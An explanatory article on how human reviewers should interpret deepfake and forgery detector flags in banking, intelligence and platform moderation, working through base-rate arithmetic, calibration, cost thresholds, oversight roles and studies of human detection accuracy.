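# Human review of AI-flagged manipulation in security decisions: reasoning, records and evidence

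## What a detector flags and what a reviewer decides

In security work, human review of AI-flagged manipulation starts with a *detector*, software that scores each incoming item for how likely it is to have been manipulated. An item may be a video, a voice recording, a passport scan or the activity of a group of accounts. *Manipulation* means altering or fabricating such material to deceive. A *reviewer* then examines the items the detector flags and either decides what to do about them or advises the person who decides.

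Identity checks are one common setting for human review. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, advises them in *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025) to combine deepfake detection with manual reviews and to train the reviewers. Payment fraud is a closely related setting. *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025), a study by the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force (FATF), describes how criminals staged a video conference with AI-generated likenesses of senior executives and got a firm's chief financial officer to transfer 25 million US dollars.

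Intelligence and military staff have to judge battlefield footage and messages that seem to come from a commander. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, recommends forensic review and command-level verification of this material alongside detectors. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) adds forensic screening of evidence, newsroom fact-checking and platform moderation. Human review of suspected fakes can be rare on platforms. The Oversight Board (2026), which rules on disputed content decisions at Meta, found that even a basic AI label on a video depended on disclosure by the user or escalation to a specialist team, and that escalation seldom happened.

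### Four kinds of manipulation

In a face-swapped video, software replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the pose, lighting and background of the original. A cloned voice is speech that a system generates or converts to sound like a particular person.

A forged identity document may be a real card with a new photograph or a complete fabrication. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for services that verify identity, require inspectors to be trained to spot signs such as damaged lamination and modified images. The FATF describes a hybrid form, in which criminals combine details from stolen documents with details of their own, then open bank accounts under the resulting identity.

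Coordinated fake accounts are harder to picture because each account can look normal on its own. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines the political version as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central to the operation. Criminals use the same method to steal. Meta (2026) reported action against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. It also reported action against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that it judged were probably being stored for later use. A dormant account gives a reviewer almost nothing to inspect on its own, so the reviewer has to look for evidence in what it has in common with the others.

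"Deepfake" is a loose term for some of this manipulation. It first referred to face-swapped videos, and Erokhin and Komendantova describe how it came to include AI-made or AI-altered images, video and voices. They point out that this breadth matters in practice because a detector tuned to the traces of face-swapping may fail on a picture that a different kind of generator made from scratch. Anyone reading a flag therefore needs to know what sort of manipulation the detector was built to find.

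### From intake to audit

Take an invented case. The account-opening desk of an online bank asks every applicant for a short identity video. In one month:

- 10,000 videos arrive.
- 100 of them are manipulated. The *base rate*, the manipulated share of all incoming items, is therefore 1%.
- The detector catches 90% of the manipulated videos.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones.

These figures do not come from a real bank. A real desk would not know the second figure, because it learns that a video was manipulated only if someone uncovers the deception. How much a single flag should worry a reviewer depends on the base rate and on both of the detector's rates.

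When an applicant submits a video, the bank receives the file and whatever the applicant's device reveals about where it came from. The device information matters because a fraudster can feed prepared footage into the channel between the camera and the bank's server, which is called an injection attack. NIST requires identity services to look for signs such as a virtual camera or an emulated device, and those signs can later help a reviewer who finds nothing odd in the picture itself.

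The detector then scores the video. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), a study of audio detectors, tested a commercial product whose "fakeness score" runs from 0% (full confidence that the clip is real) to 100% (full confidence that it is fake). Such a score can be read as a probability only if the detector has good *calibration*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the clips it scores at 80% are fake.

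The threshold is the score at which the system raises a *flag*. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026), which concerns fake images, uses a common threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats a score at that threshold as uninformative. If the bank lowers the threshold, the detector catches more manipulated videos but produces more *false alarms*, genuine items treated as manipulated. If the bank raises it, there are fewer false alarms but more *misses*, manipulated items treated as genuine. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the decision before a reviewer sees anything. At this desk, unflagged videos go straight through, so the reviewer can correct false alarms but never sees the misses.

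Suppose the score of this video passes the threshold. A reviewer watches it and checks the device signals, the identity document and any history for the applicant. The evidence shown to the reviewer depends on how the system is designed. Under the NIST rules, a service that offers a human referee to people who failed an automated fraud check must give that referee a summary of the failed results. The rules also call for random requests in live video sessions, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face, which a face-swapping system may handle badly.

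The reviewer reaches a conclusion and takes an action. The bank might open the account, refuse it, or ask for a second video or a visit to a branch. The *decision record* stores what the detector flagged, what the reviewer saw, concluded and did, and why. A decision has *auditability* if someone who wasn't involved in it, such as an auditor months later, can use the record to reconstruct it and test whether it was sound.

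By then the *ground truth*, whether the video was in fact manipulated, may or may not be known. NIST requires services to notify people at a validated address that an identity check has taken place in their name, with instructions for disowning it, so a victim of impersonation can object. When the desk turns away an honest applicant, the mistake is harder to detect. The applicant can use the complaints procedure that the same rules require, or can simply open an account elsewhere, in which case the bank's data will never show the mistake.

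### Altered, deceptive, and what to do about it

A reviewer who opens a flagged video has three separate questions to answer: whether it has been altered, whether it deceives anyone who relies on it, and what the organisation should do. People often treat these as one question, and calling a video "fake" makes this more likely.

An applicant's phone may use AI to clean up the sound in her identity video. She is still who she claims to be, the words are hers, and the bank is not misled. By the definition above, this is not manipulation, so a flag on the video is a false alarm even though the detector found real traces of processing.

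In tests, detectors can reject genuine recordings that have undergone harmless processing. Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Real?*, ran genuine audiobook recordings and synthetic versions of the same sentences through speech-restoration software. One detector, which they had fine-tuned without any restored speech, accepted only about 12% of the restored genuine recordings as genuine. Adding restored speech to its training raised this to about 88%. Training can therefore partly fix the problem if the developer anticipates the kind of processing involved. Training on a different harmless change, a conversion that makes a voice breathy or creaky, did not fix it.

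A further test by the same group shows why a single real-or-fake label is too coarse. They trained a model to sort recordings into four classes, genuine or synthetic speech, each with or without voice conversion. In one run on 8,000 recordings, the model made only 2 errors about whether a recording had been converted. It had much more trouble telling whether a real person had spoken, and classed 683 of the 2,000 converted genuine recordings as synthetic.

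A provenance watermark, a hidden signal that identifies where audio comes from, can also make a detector flag genuine speech. *The Watermark Shortcut* reports that adding one such watermark to genuine English speech raised the commercial detector's false-alarm rate from about 4% to 13%. The test used 100 clips per watermark, so the rise is about nine recordings, and one of the other watermarks made no difference.

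Deception also occurs without alteration. NIST's list of threats to identity checks includes a person who uses a stolen passport. The passport is authentic, so a forgery detector should pass it. Real footage with a false caption also deceives without being altered. When something has been altered, the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording in which a single edited word turns "I won the election" into "I stole the election".

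They argue that the harm an edit does depends on its context. A podcast producer who smooths a sentence and discloses it has done the same technical thing as a fraudster who edits a voice in a phone call. The two differ in disclosure, consent and what the listener had reason to trust, none of which a detector can measure from the waveform. This is probably the best reason for having a reviewer, who can ask the applicant, phone the supposed caller back, or find out what the recipient believed. It is also a reason to give the reviewer access to such facts, since a reviewer who sees only the video and the score has little information that the detector lacked.

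After settling both of those matters, a reviewer still has to decide what to do. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* covers a digitally altered protest video that the Board judged to carry a high risk of deceiving the public. The Board nonetheless agreed that Meta could leave it up, with a "High-Risk" label and priority for fact-checking. Engadget's writer found it very unclear why such a video should stay online. The complaint is fair, but it concerns policy, since nobody in the dispute thought the video was authentic. In the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the remedy for an AI-generated conflict video was again a label. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), by contrast, records that the Board overturned the company's decision to leave the video up.

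A reviewer can also act before answering the other questions. For example, a reviewer who cannot tell whether a video from someone opening an account is altered may still ask for a live call. The call would delay an honest applicant by a few minutes, while refusing the account on the same evidence would harm that applicant far more.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

People use "human in the loop" to describe very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting these jobs by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

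The invented desk could work in two ways. In one, the bank neither opens nor refuses an account after a flag until a reviewer signs off. In the other, the system refuses every flagged applicant after 24 hours unless a supervisor steps in. The screen, the evidence and the employee could be identical in both. But if the employee falls ill for a week, flagged applicants wait in a queue at the first desk, while the second refuses them. Older scales of automation place approval and a timed veto at adjacent levels, and Baum and Laux object that this hides a difference in kind.

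They count a compulsory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. NIST in effect requires one when a service searches an applicant's face against its whole database and finds an apparent duplicate. The service may not decline the enrolment until a person has checked the match, because the applicant may have a twin.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on which process is meant. A reviewer who must sign off on flagged videos is in the loop for those but has no part in the unflagged ones, which are the great majority. A manager who sets the detector's threshold and revises it based on the results is on the loop. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory, since the manager shapes future decisions without touching any single one. A colleague who reads the logs every Friday and corrects the settings is also on the loop, but the correction follows the decisions, and Baum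 and Laux call it asynchronous. If the bank instead holds its decisions until the Friday reading, the colleague can still stop each one. The distinction depends on whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes.

An auditor works after the fact. Baum and Laux leave such work outside their main scope but grant that the boundary is permeable. The Friday log-reader and the auditor may study the same files, but the log-reader does so to correct the process, while the auditor's job is to establish whether past decisions were sound and report on it to someone else. The auditor's findings may lead the bank to reopen an account or change a threshold, but the original decision has already had its effect, and the auditor depends on the record for almost everything.

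A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop, and each decision depends on that click, but the reviewer exercises no judgment. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and placed to intervene effectively (the law has its own tests for this). Their harder case is the employee who must supervise a process they also work in. Familiarity with the process helps this person notice trouble but also makes it harder to keep a critical distance. Where a bank can't afford a second person at the desk, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent overseer at a higher level look for patterns across many decisions, and designing the reviewer's screen to show where the reviewer's judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

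## Why a flag is not proof of manipulation

The case for putting a reviewer behind a detector rests on four premises:

1. Detectors make mistakes in use, and more of them than their results on older tests suggest.
2. A detector's score does not give the probability that an item is manipulated.
3. Some of the evidence that would settle the matter lies outside the file.
4. A reviewer can supply what the detector lacks.

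Someone could accept the first three and still reject human review, because a reviewer may lack the skill, time or access to use outside evidence well. Only studies of reviewers at work can settle the fourth.

### How detectors fail in use

Researchers often summarise a detector's skill as its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Many detectors score close to 1 on academic collections of fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors on material that journalists and social media users had found suspicious during 2024. Compared with the academic collections, the AUC of freely available detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The best commercial products correctly classified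 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labels partly depended on the kind of product being tested. When the team could not trace a recording to its source, it labelled the recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Newer tests are no more reassuring than those results, which come from the fakes and detectors of 2024. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake, after simulating the compression that social platforms apply. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on only 1% of genuine videos, the best detector caught 14% of the fakes, and 16 of the 18 caught 4% or less.

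Results for still images vary more. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many in support of false claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten purpose-built visual detectors caught 28% of the fakes and flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, averaging 52% and 6%. The strongest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs.

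A detector learns the statistical traces left by the generators in its training data, so it may do worse on fakes from a new generator that leaves different traces. Erokhin and Komendantova report that Xception, a widely used baseline detector, has an average AUC of 0.95 on data like its training data and 0.77 on other collections. The same weakness motivates *DF26* (2026), a benchmark of faked public speaking made with recent generators such as Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. Liu and colleagues also found that three detectors tended to give fakes from one generator *lower* scores than genuine videos. The detectors were apparently responding to a real difference, but in the wrong direction.

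Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *What I See is What I Hear* that detectors look for traces left by altering an authentic recording, such as a mismatch between a changed soundtrack and an untouched picture. A clip made entirely from scratch has no such traces. It may still carry traces of its generator, so this limitation applies mainly to detectors that search for mismatches.

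Compression makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and many of the traces are in that detail. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect by testing the same videos before and after repeated compression. WaveRep, the detector that had caught 14%, had an AUC of 0.93 on the uncompressed videos and close to 0.5 after five rounds. A bank that records applicants through its own app avoids this reposting, so the result matters more for footage taken from social media. The bank is more exposed to false alarms from common camera faults, which the study also found. On genuine videos with effects such as autofocus hunting or sensor noise, the false-alarm rate of a detector called D3 rose by 39 percentage points. An honest applicant using a cheap phone in poor light could look suspicious for the same reason.

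An attacker can also alter a file to evade a detector. Erokhin and Komendantova describe small, hard-to-see changes to an image's high-frequency content that suppress the traces a detector depends on. Some work against several families of detector at once. Cruder methods can also succeed. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) reports that a detector flagged an AI-generated image but classified it as authentic after it was cropped or its resolution was lowered.

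TRIED is a benchmark that judges detection tools by how useful they are in practice. WITNESS, the civil-society organisation that developed it, drew on cases examined between March 2023 and April 2025 by its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic specialists. Detection tools were useless on a video that purported to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, because its quality was so poor. Detectors were inconclusive on a walkie-talkie recording from the Sudanese civil war, because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the speech in their training data. Online detectors flagged an authentic video of a former chief minister of Yangon, in Myanmar. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public tools and got conflicting results, and one tool classed the original as manipulated.

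People bring cases like these to specialists because they are hard, so the cases show how detectors fail but not how often. The benchmarks are also skewed toward hard cases, because their makers chose realistic or disputed material. None of the benchmarks measures the error rate of an identity-check product on a bank's own applicants. But there is strong evidence that detectors err often enough in use to matter, which is all the argument requires.

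### From a flag to a probability

At the invented account-opening desk, the detector correctly flags 90 of the month's 100 manipulated videos and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The reviewer therefore receives 585 flags, of which only 15.4% are correct.

Now suppose that a fraud ring targets the bank and the base rate rises to 10%. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 manipulated videos and 450 of the 9,000 genuine ones. Of these 1,350 flags, 66.7% are correct, although nothing about the detector has changed. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of manipulated items that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine items that it flags,

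share of flags that are correct = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to rates from the two 2026 benchmarks. The benchmarks used circulating images and reposted videos, so the rates illustrate the arithmetic but do not predict how any product would perform at a bank.

| Detector | Source of rates | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Correct flags at 1% base rate | Correct flags at 10% base rate |
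|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The desk's detector | invented | 90% | 5% | 15.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yu and colleagues | 60% | 1.6% | 28% | 81% |
| B-Free | Yu and colleagues | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 56% |
| FakeVLM | Yu and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 1.3% | 13% |
| WaveRep, set to 1% false alarms | Liu and colleagues | 14% | 1% | 12% | 61% |

FakeVLM detects more fakes than any other real system in the table, but it also flags half of all genuine items. If 1% of items are manipulated, a flag from FakeVLM therefore raises the probability that an item is manipulated to only 1.3%.

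Published figures for how often a product's flags are correct can mislead for the same reason. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detection systems, five of them commercial, on 100 hand-picked images, of which 79 were fake. If a program flagged every image, 79% of its flags would be correct on that set, compared with about 1% at the desk.

### What a score of 0.9 means

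A score carries more information than a flag, but the probability of manipulation also depends on how common manipulation is. A reviewer who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of manipulation can therefore be wrong, even if the detector was calibrated. Suppose the developer calibrated it on a test set that was half manipulated, and nine of every ten items that scored 0.9 were manipulated. Since the two kinds were equally common, a manipulated item is nine times as likely as a genuine one to get that score. This factor is the score's *likelihood ratio*. At the bank, genuine videos outnumber manipulated ones by 99 to 1, so for every 9 manipulated videos with this score there will be 99 genuine ones. The probability of manipulation is then 9 out of 108, or 8.3%. If 10% of the videos were manipulated, it would be 50%.

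That calculation assumes the scores are well calibrated, and some commercial scores are not. TruthScan ranked the VendorBench images well, with an AUC of 0.92, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it classified all 21 genuine images and 51 of the 79 fakes as genuine. This means 71% of the 72 images it scored as more likely genuine than fake were fake. The high share of fakes in the set contributes to that figure, but a customer who trusted the default threshold would still have missed most of the fakes. Deshmukh and colleagues found that Hive, another commercial product, and the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8 also ranked images well but made poor default decisions.

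Very high scores are no safer as proof of manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' test, most of the detectors built on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, classed most videos as real. Yet they also gave some genuine videos some of their highest scores for being fake. Fact-checkers often tell WITNESS that they have difficulty interpreting confidence scores.

A bank can partly fix this by taking past cases whose ground truth it later learned and working out how often the videos in each score band proved to be manipulated. The result will hold for its own applicants until the base rate or the fraudsters' tools change. It will be least reliable for low scores, because nobody reviews unflagged videos. The premise about scores therefore applies fully to a score as the vendor supplies it, but less to one the bank has checked against its own outcomes.

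### When a 15% chance is enough

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify action. Let *p* be the probability that an item is manipulated, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the item as manipulated has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA, since the cost arises only if the item is genuine. Treating it as genuine has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. It is cheaper to treat the item as manipulated when

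(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_M,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, this action threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A video flagged at the desk has a 15.4% probability of being manipulated, so the bank does better to treat it as manipulated than to accept it. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, refusing all 585 flagged applicants does 495 units of harm, while accepting them all does 90 × 20 = 1,800. The two policies do equal harm when a miss is 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

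The harm from a false alarm depends on how the bank responds to the flag, so the same 15.4% can justify a live call but not a refusal. The applicant bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal, so a bank that counts only its own losses will refuse too readily.

Under the formula, it is sometimes better to treat a probable fake as genuine. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) describe an incident from December 2025, when an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster appeared on social media after a minor earthquake. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. If the picture had been genuine, ignoring it could have killed people. When wrongly dismissing a picture could do that much harm, staff need to be almost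 certain it is fake before they dismiss it.

### Evidence outside the file

Network Rail settled the question by looking at the bridge, which was more conclusive than any analysis of the picture could have been. With some edits, analysing the picture does not help at all. Yu and colleagues' benchmark includes a photograph that, according to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, someone submitted to show that a fire hazard was gone. An edit had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 systems they tested flagged the edited version while accepting the original, though anyone with both photographs can see the difference at once. The benchmark has 20 such pairs, and on 17 of them most of the systems accepted both versions.

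Investigators often start by checking where an item first appeared, who posted it and what else shows the same event. When detection tools disagreed about one image, the WITNESS teams tracked related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used further image analysis to conclude that it was authentic. Journalists also compare footage with satellite images and talk to witnesses. The benchmark labels used to score detectors also depend heavily on outside evidence. Chandra and colleagues searched for original sources, and Yu and colleagues included an AI image only if evidence such as the creator's disclosure or a published investigation supported the label. Both groups discarded items they could not resolve, so their work does not show how often a reviewer will find such evidence.

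A private phone call has no public history to trace. According to anlen and Wojciak, fact-checkers examining fabricated calls often have little to go on besides the detector. An organisation that knows the supposed speaker can also call that person back. In the staged video conference that the FATF describes, the chief financial officer could have rung one of the executives on a number from the company's own directory, and the quality of the fake would not have affected the answer. A call-back fails if the criminal has already changed the number on file. It also helps little when a stranger opens an account, because the bank has only the number the applicant gave it.

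Provenance data is a record of a file's origin and editing that travels with the file. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the device or program that makes the record gathers statements about the file into a claim and signs it cryptographically. The record can include a hash, a short code computed from the file's content. Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the hash, which will not match if the content has changed. A valid record shows who signed it and that the file's content has not changed since, but it cannot show that the signer was honest or that nobody staged the scene.

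Erokhin and Komendantova stress that missing provenance data does not prove manipulation. The scheme works only if the makers of cameras, software and platforms adopt it, and platforms that re-encode an upload may also rewrite its metadata. Suppose that 95% of genuine videos and 99% of manipulated ones reach the reviewer without a provenance record. A manipulated video is then only 1.04 times as likely as a genuine one to lack a record, so a missing record raises the probability that a flagged video is manipulated from 15.4% to just 15.9%. A missing record would be much stronger evidence if the bank's own app signed every recording, because genuine videos would then almost never arrive unsigned.

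Software can also use evidence from outside the image file, which complicates the case for human review. Yu and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 126 images in two forms, one with surrounding material such as the text of a post and one cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered the share of fakes the models caught by 13 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 flagged pictures of a fake cricket celebration as doubtful when the caption placed it at the 2026 final, but classified them as genuine without the caption. This is good evidence for looking beyond the file, but it doesn't establish whether a person or software should do so.

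### If detectors keep improving

Retraining improves detectors, so one could argue that the weakness described here is temporary. When Chandra and colleagues retrained open detectors on part of their 2024 collection, AUC rose by an average of 58% for video and 81% for audio. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a system designed to keep adapting as fakes change. Deshmukh and colleagues name two commercial products, Neural Defend and Reality Defender, that an organisation could plausibly trust without human review.

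Base rates make that conclusion premature. Neural Defend caught 77 of the 78 fakes on which it gave a verdict, and it wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 genuine images. At those rates it would flag about 99 manipulated videos at the desk and about 1,414 genuine ones, so only 6.5% of its flags would be correct. Three errors in 21 give only a very rough estimate of the false-flag rate, and the images were deliberately hard. But a sample of 21 with no errors would be just as weak as evidence, because a product that flags 13% of genuine images would still flag none of the 21 about one time in twenty.

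Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulated videos at a base rate of 1%, and the bank wants 95% of flags to be correct. The detector could then wrongly flag only about 0.05% of genuine videos, a hundredth of the rate at the invented desk. If good detection drives fraudsters to other banks, the base rate falls, and a larger share of the remaining flags are false alarms.

Attackers will also adapt. Pasternak and colleagues assume an attacker who generates several versions of a clip and sends the best one, and that person could first test the versions on a public detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. Liu and colleagues point out that if a generator's output matched real video in both its fine statistics and its content, a detector that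 examines only the video could not tell the two apart, however much it improved. They propose building a signature into the generator, but this would not help against criminals who use a generator without one.

Neither reply shows that every flag needs a reviewer. The action threshold may justify an automatic response when the base rate is high or the response is mild, such as asking for a second video. Attackers can also adapt to reviewers, for instance by forging a document to support a forged face.

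How much review at the desk can add depends on how well reviewers can tell the 90 manipulated videos from the 495 genuine ones. Telling them apart is at least possible, since WITNESS's human experts recognised that their own detector had raised a false alarm about an audio recording of Ghana's president. But people who judged 22 of Liu and colleagues' clips by eye did little better than chance. Reviewers would also need to be very accurate for review to help. A reviewer who cleared all 495 genuine videos but also cleared 25 manipulated ones would be right about 96% of the flags. With a miss counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, those 25 mistakes would be as bad as 500 false alarms, slightly worse than the 495 that would result from refusing every flagged applicant without review.

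## How well people judge manipulation, alone and after seeing a flag

Experiments suggest that most people who judge by eye would clear more than 25 of the invented desk's 90 manipulated videos, enough to cancel out the benefit of review.

### Judging by eye

*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) cites *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that people can perform close to chance when judging manipulation unaided. The 2025 study covered images, audio, video and audiovisual clips under conditions like those online. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro also cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) by Diel and colleagues, which found that people identify manipulated videos less reliably than authentic ones and that brief training or feedback brings only modest gains.

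In Soprano and colleagues' own experiment, people were also more likely to miss a manipulated video than to call an authentic one manipulated. In October 2025 they paid crowd workers, nearly all in the United States, to judge 96 videos from two research collections, and gathered ten judgments on each video. Three quarters of the videos had altered sound, altered pictures or both. Workers missed the manipulation in 54.7% of judgments on manipulated videos from one collection and 36.7% from the other. They raised false alarms in 22.5% of judgments on authentic videos in each collection.

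Taking a majority vote cut false alarms to 1 in 12 authentic videos, but it raised the share of manipulated videos missed to 72% in the first collection and 44% in the second. Voting cancels out random mistakes. However, when a clip fools most people, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than one person's judgment.

Workers who correctly called a video manipulated often misidentified what was wrong with it. In the second collection, when only the sound had been altered, workers blamed the picture alone in 72% of correct verdicts and the sound alone in about 1%. A reviewer can therefore reach the right verdict and sincerely give a false reason for it.

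People's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgments are correct. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed 280 people a mixture of real portraits and faces made by StyleGAN2, a generator that is now old. Overall accuracy was 62%, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85% and was below 50% for one image in five. Participants were about equally confident whichever image they saw. Some had received simple help in spotting fakes, but none of the three kinds improved accuracy significantly.

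### Feedback on the same videos

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people get better at telling real videos from fake ones after learning the right answers. The study recruited 110 people through an online work platform. They judged 40 videos, half of them fake, and saw the correct answer after each judgment. They then judged the same videos again in a new order. Later, they repeated both phases with 40 videos from a second collection.

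| Video set | Measure | First viewing | Second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | Accuracy | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| FakeAVCeleb | Misses, as a share of fakes | 49% | 39% |
| FakeAVCeleb | False alarms, as a share of real videos | 24% | 25% |
| DFDC | Accuracy | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| DFDC | Misses, as a share of fakes | 53% | 39% |
| DFDC | False alarms, as a share of real videos | 28% | 25% |

The gains in accuracy are statistically solid, but they do not show that anyone became better at spotting fakes. Participants had already seen the answer to every question by the second viewing, so someone who remembered every label would have scored 100% without learning anything about manipulation.

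Participants forgot or disregarded much of what they had seen. On the first set, they corrected 44% of their wrong answers but also changed 18% of their right answers to wrong ones. A general tendency to answer "fake" more often probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because it would also have raised false alarms, which barely changed. The remaining explanations are that participants became better at perceiving manipulation or that they remembered particular videos. Only new videos in the second phase could have distinguished between these explanations.

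The study contains a rough substitute for that test. Participants had received feedback on all 40 videos in the first set before they saw the second. Their accuracy on the new videos was 59.5%, lower than the 63.3% they had started with. The second set may be harder, which would hide a real improvement, but these results show no sign that the learning carried over.

Participants also overestimated their accuracy. After both phases, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points on the first set and 13 on the second. More confident participants were somewhat more accurate on the first set, but confidence and accuracy were not significantly related on the second.

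At the desk, a reviewer with the same error rates as people viewing the FakeAVCeleb clips for the first time would clear about 44 of the 90 manipulated videos and reject about 121 of the 495 genuine ones. If a miss again counts as 20 false alarms, these errors do as much harm as about 1,000 false alarms, compared with 495 if the bank refused every flagged applicant. The comparison is crude because the clips come from older research collections and half of them were fake. But it suggests that a bank gains little by showing an untrained employee the same picture that the detector checked.

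### Training intelligence analysts

A course that teaches general signs of manipulation is more likely to help with new material. Kamali and colleagues tested such a course on 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online presentation by an expert, and then judged 40 different images. Roughly half the images were AI-generated.

The presentation used 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones to illustrate five kinds of sign:

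- implausible anatomy, such as malformed hands
- stylistic traces, such as waxy skin
- objects or lettering that could not work as shown
- violations of physics, such as inconsistent shadows
- scenes that do not fit their culture or period

It also warned analysts against relying on any single sign and showed that ordinary photographs have flaws of their own, such as compression marks.

Accuracy reportedly rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. The reported gain was 14.2 points on real images (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7) and 4 points on AI-generated images (−5.8 to 13.8, which includes zero). Several earlier courses had made people better at catching fakes but more suspicious of real pictures. A gain concentrated on real pictures would therefore help a desk where most flags are false alarms.

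The paper's coefficients do not support that reading. The researchers divided the images into two sets, and one group of analysts judged set A before the training and set B after it, while the other group did the reverse. The reported effects are the second group's improvement minus the first group's. On real images, the second group improved by 10 points and the first got worse by 4, so the reported effect is 14 points. But if the training helped both groups equally and the two sets were equally hard, this difference would be zero, however much the training helped. The difference mainly reflects that set A was easier than set B.

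The table avoids this problem by comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same images. It uses the published coefficients, which are rounded, so each gain could be off by about a point.

| Images | Set A, untrained → trained | Set B, untrained → trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |

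On this comparison, the gain is smaller and falls mostly on the AI-generated images. This fits another analysis in the same paper, in which the analysts became significantly better at telling the two kinds of image apart and slightly more inclined to answer "AI-generated", though the second change could be chance. A gain concentrated on real photographs would have made them less inclined to give that answer. The training therefore probably worked, but there is little evidence that it protects genuine material from false rejection. At the desk, a drop of 14 percentage points in false rejections would spare about 70 of the 495 honest applicants, and a drop of 3 points would spare about 15.

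Even the smaller gain could reduce harm. With the untrained analysts' average error rates, review at the desk would do about 580 units of harm, more than refusing everyone, and with the trained analysts' rates it would do about 420. These rates come from still images, which analysts viewed for an average of 27 seconds each, and nobody has shown that they hold for identity videos. The researchers also tested the analysts immediately after the session, so the effect may fade within weeks.

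### What professionals add

Before the training, the analysts did about as well as members of the public had done on the larger collection the images came from. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63% and those with some scored about 74%, but each group had only about ten people. Analysts with more than a year of experience did not do noticeably better than those with less than a year.

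All these scores measure what someone can see by zooming in on a picture. Forensic specialists, such as those who work with WITNESS, also investigate evidence outside the file. An experiment that gives people one picture and a choice of two answers excludes nearly all of this work, so it cannot measure how well an examiner would do with the usual tools and enough time.

Examiners may also differ from lay viewers in how precisely they describe what they see. The analysts' optional comments became more specific after training. Earlier comments included "something looks off", while a later one noted compression marks in the clothes but not in the hair, although both were equally in focus. A colleague can check the later comment against the picture and, if it is wrong, say why, which is hard to do with a comment as vague as the first.

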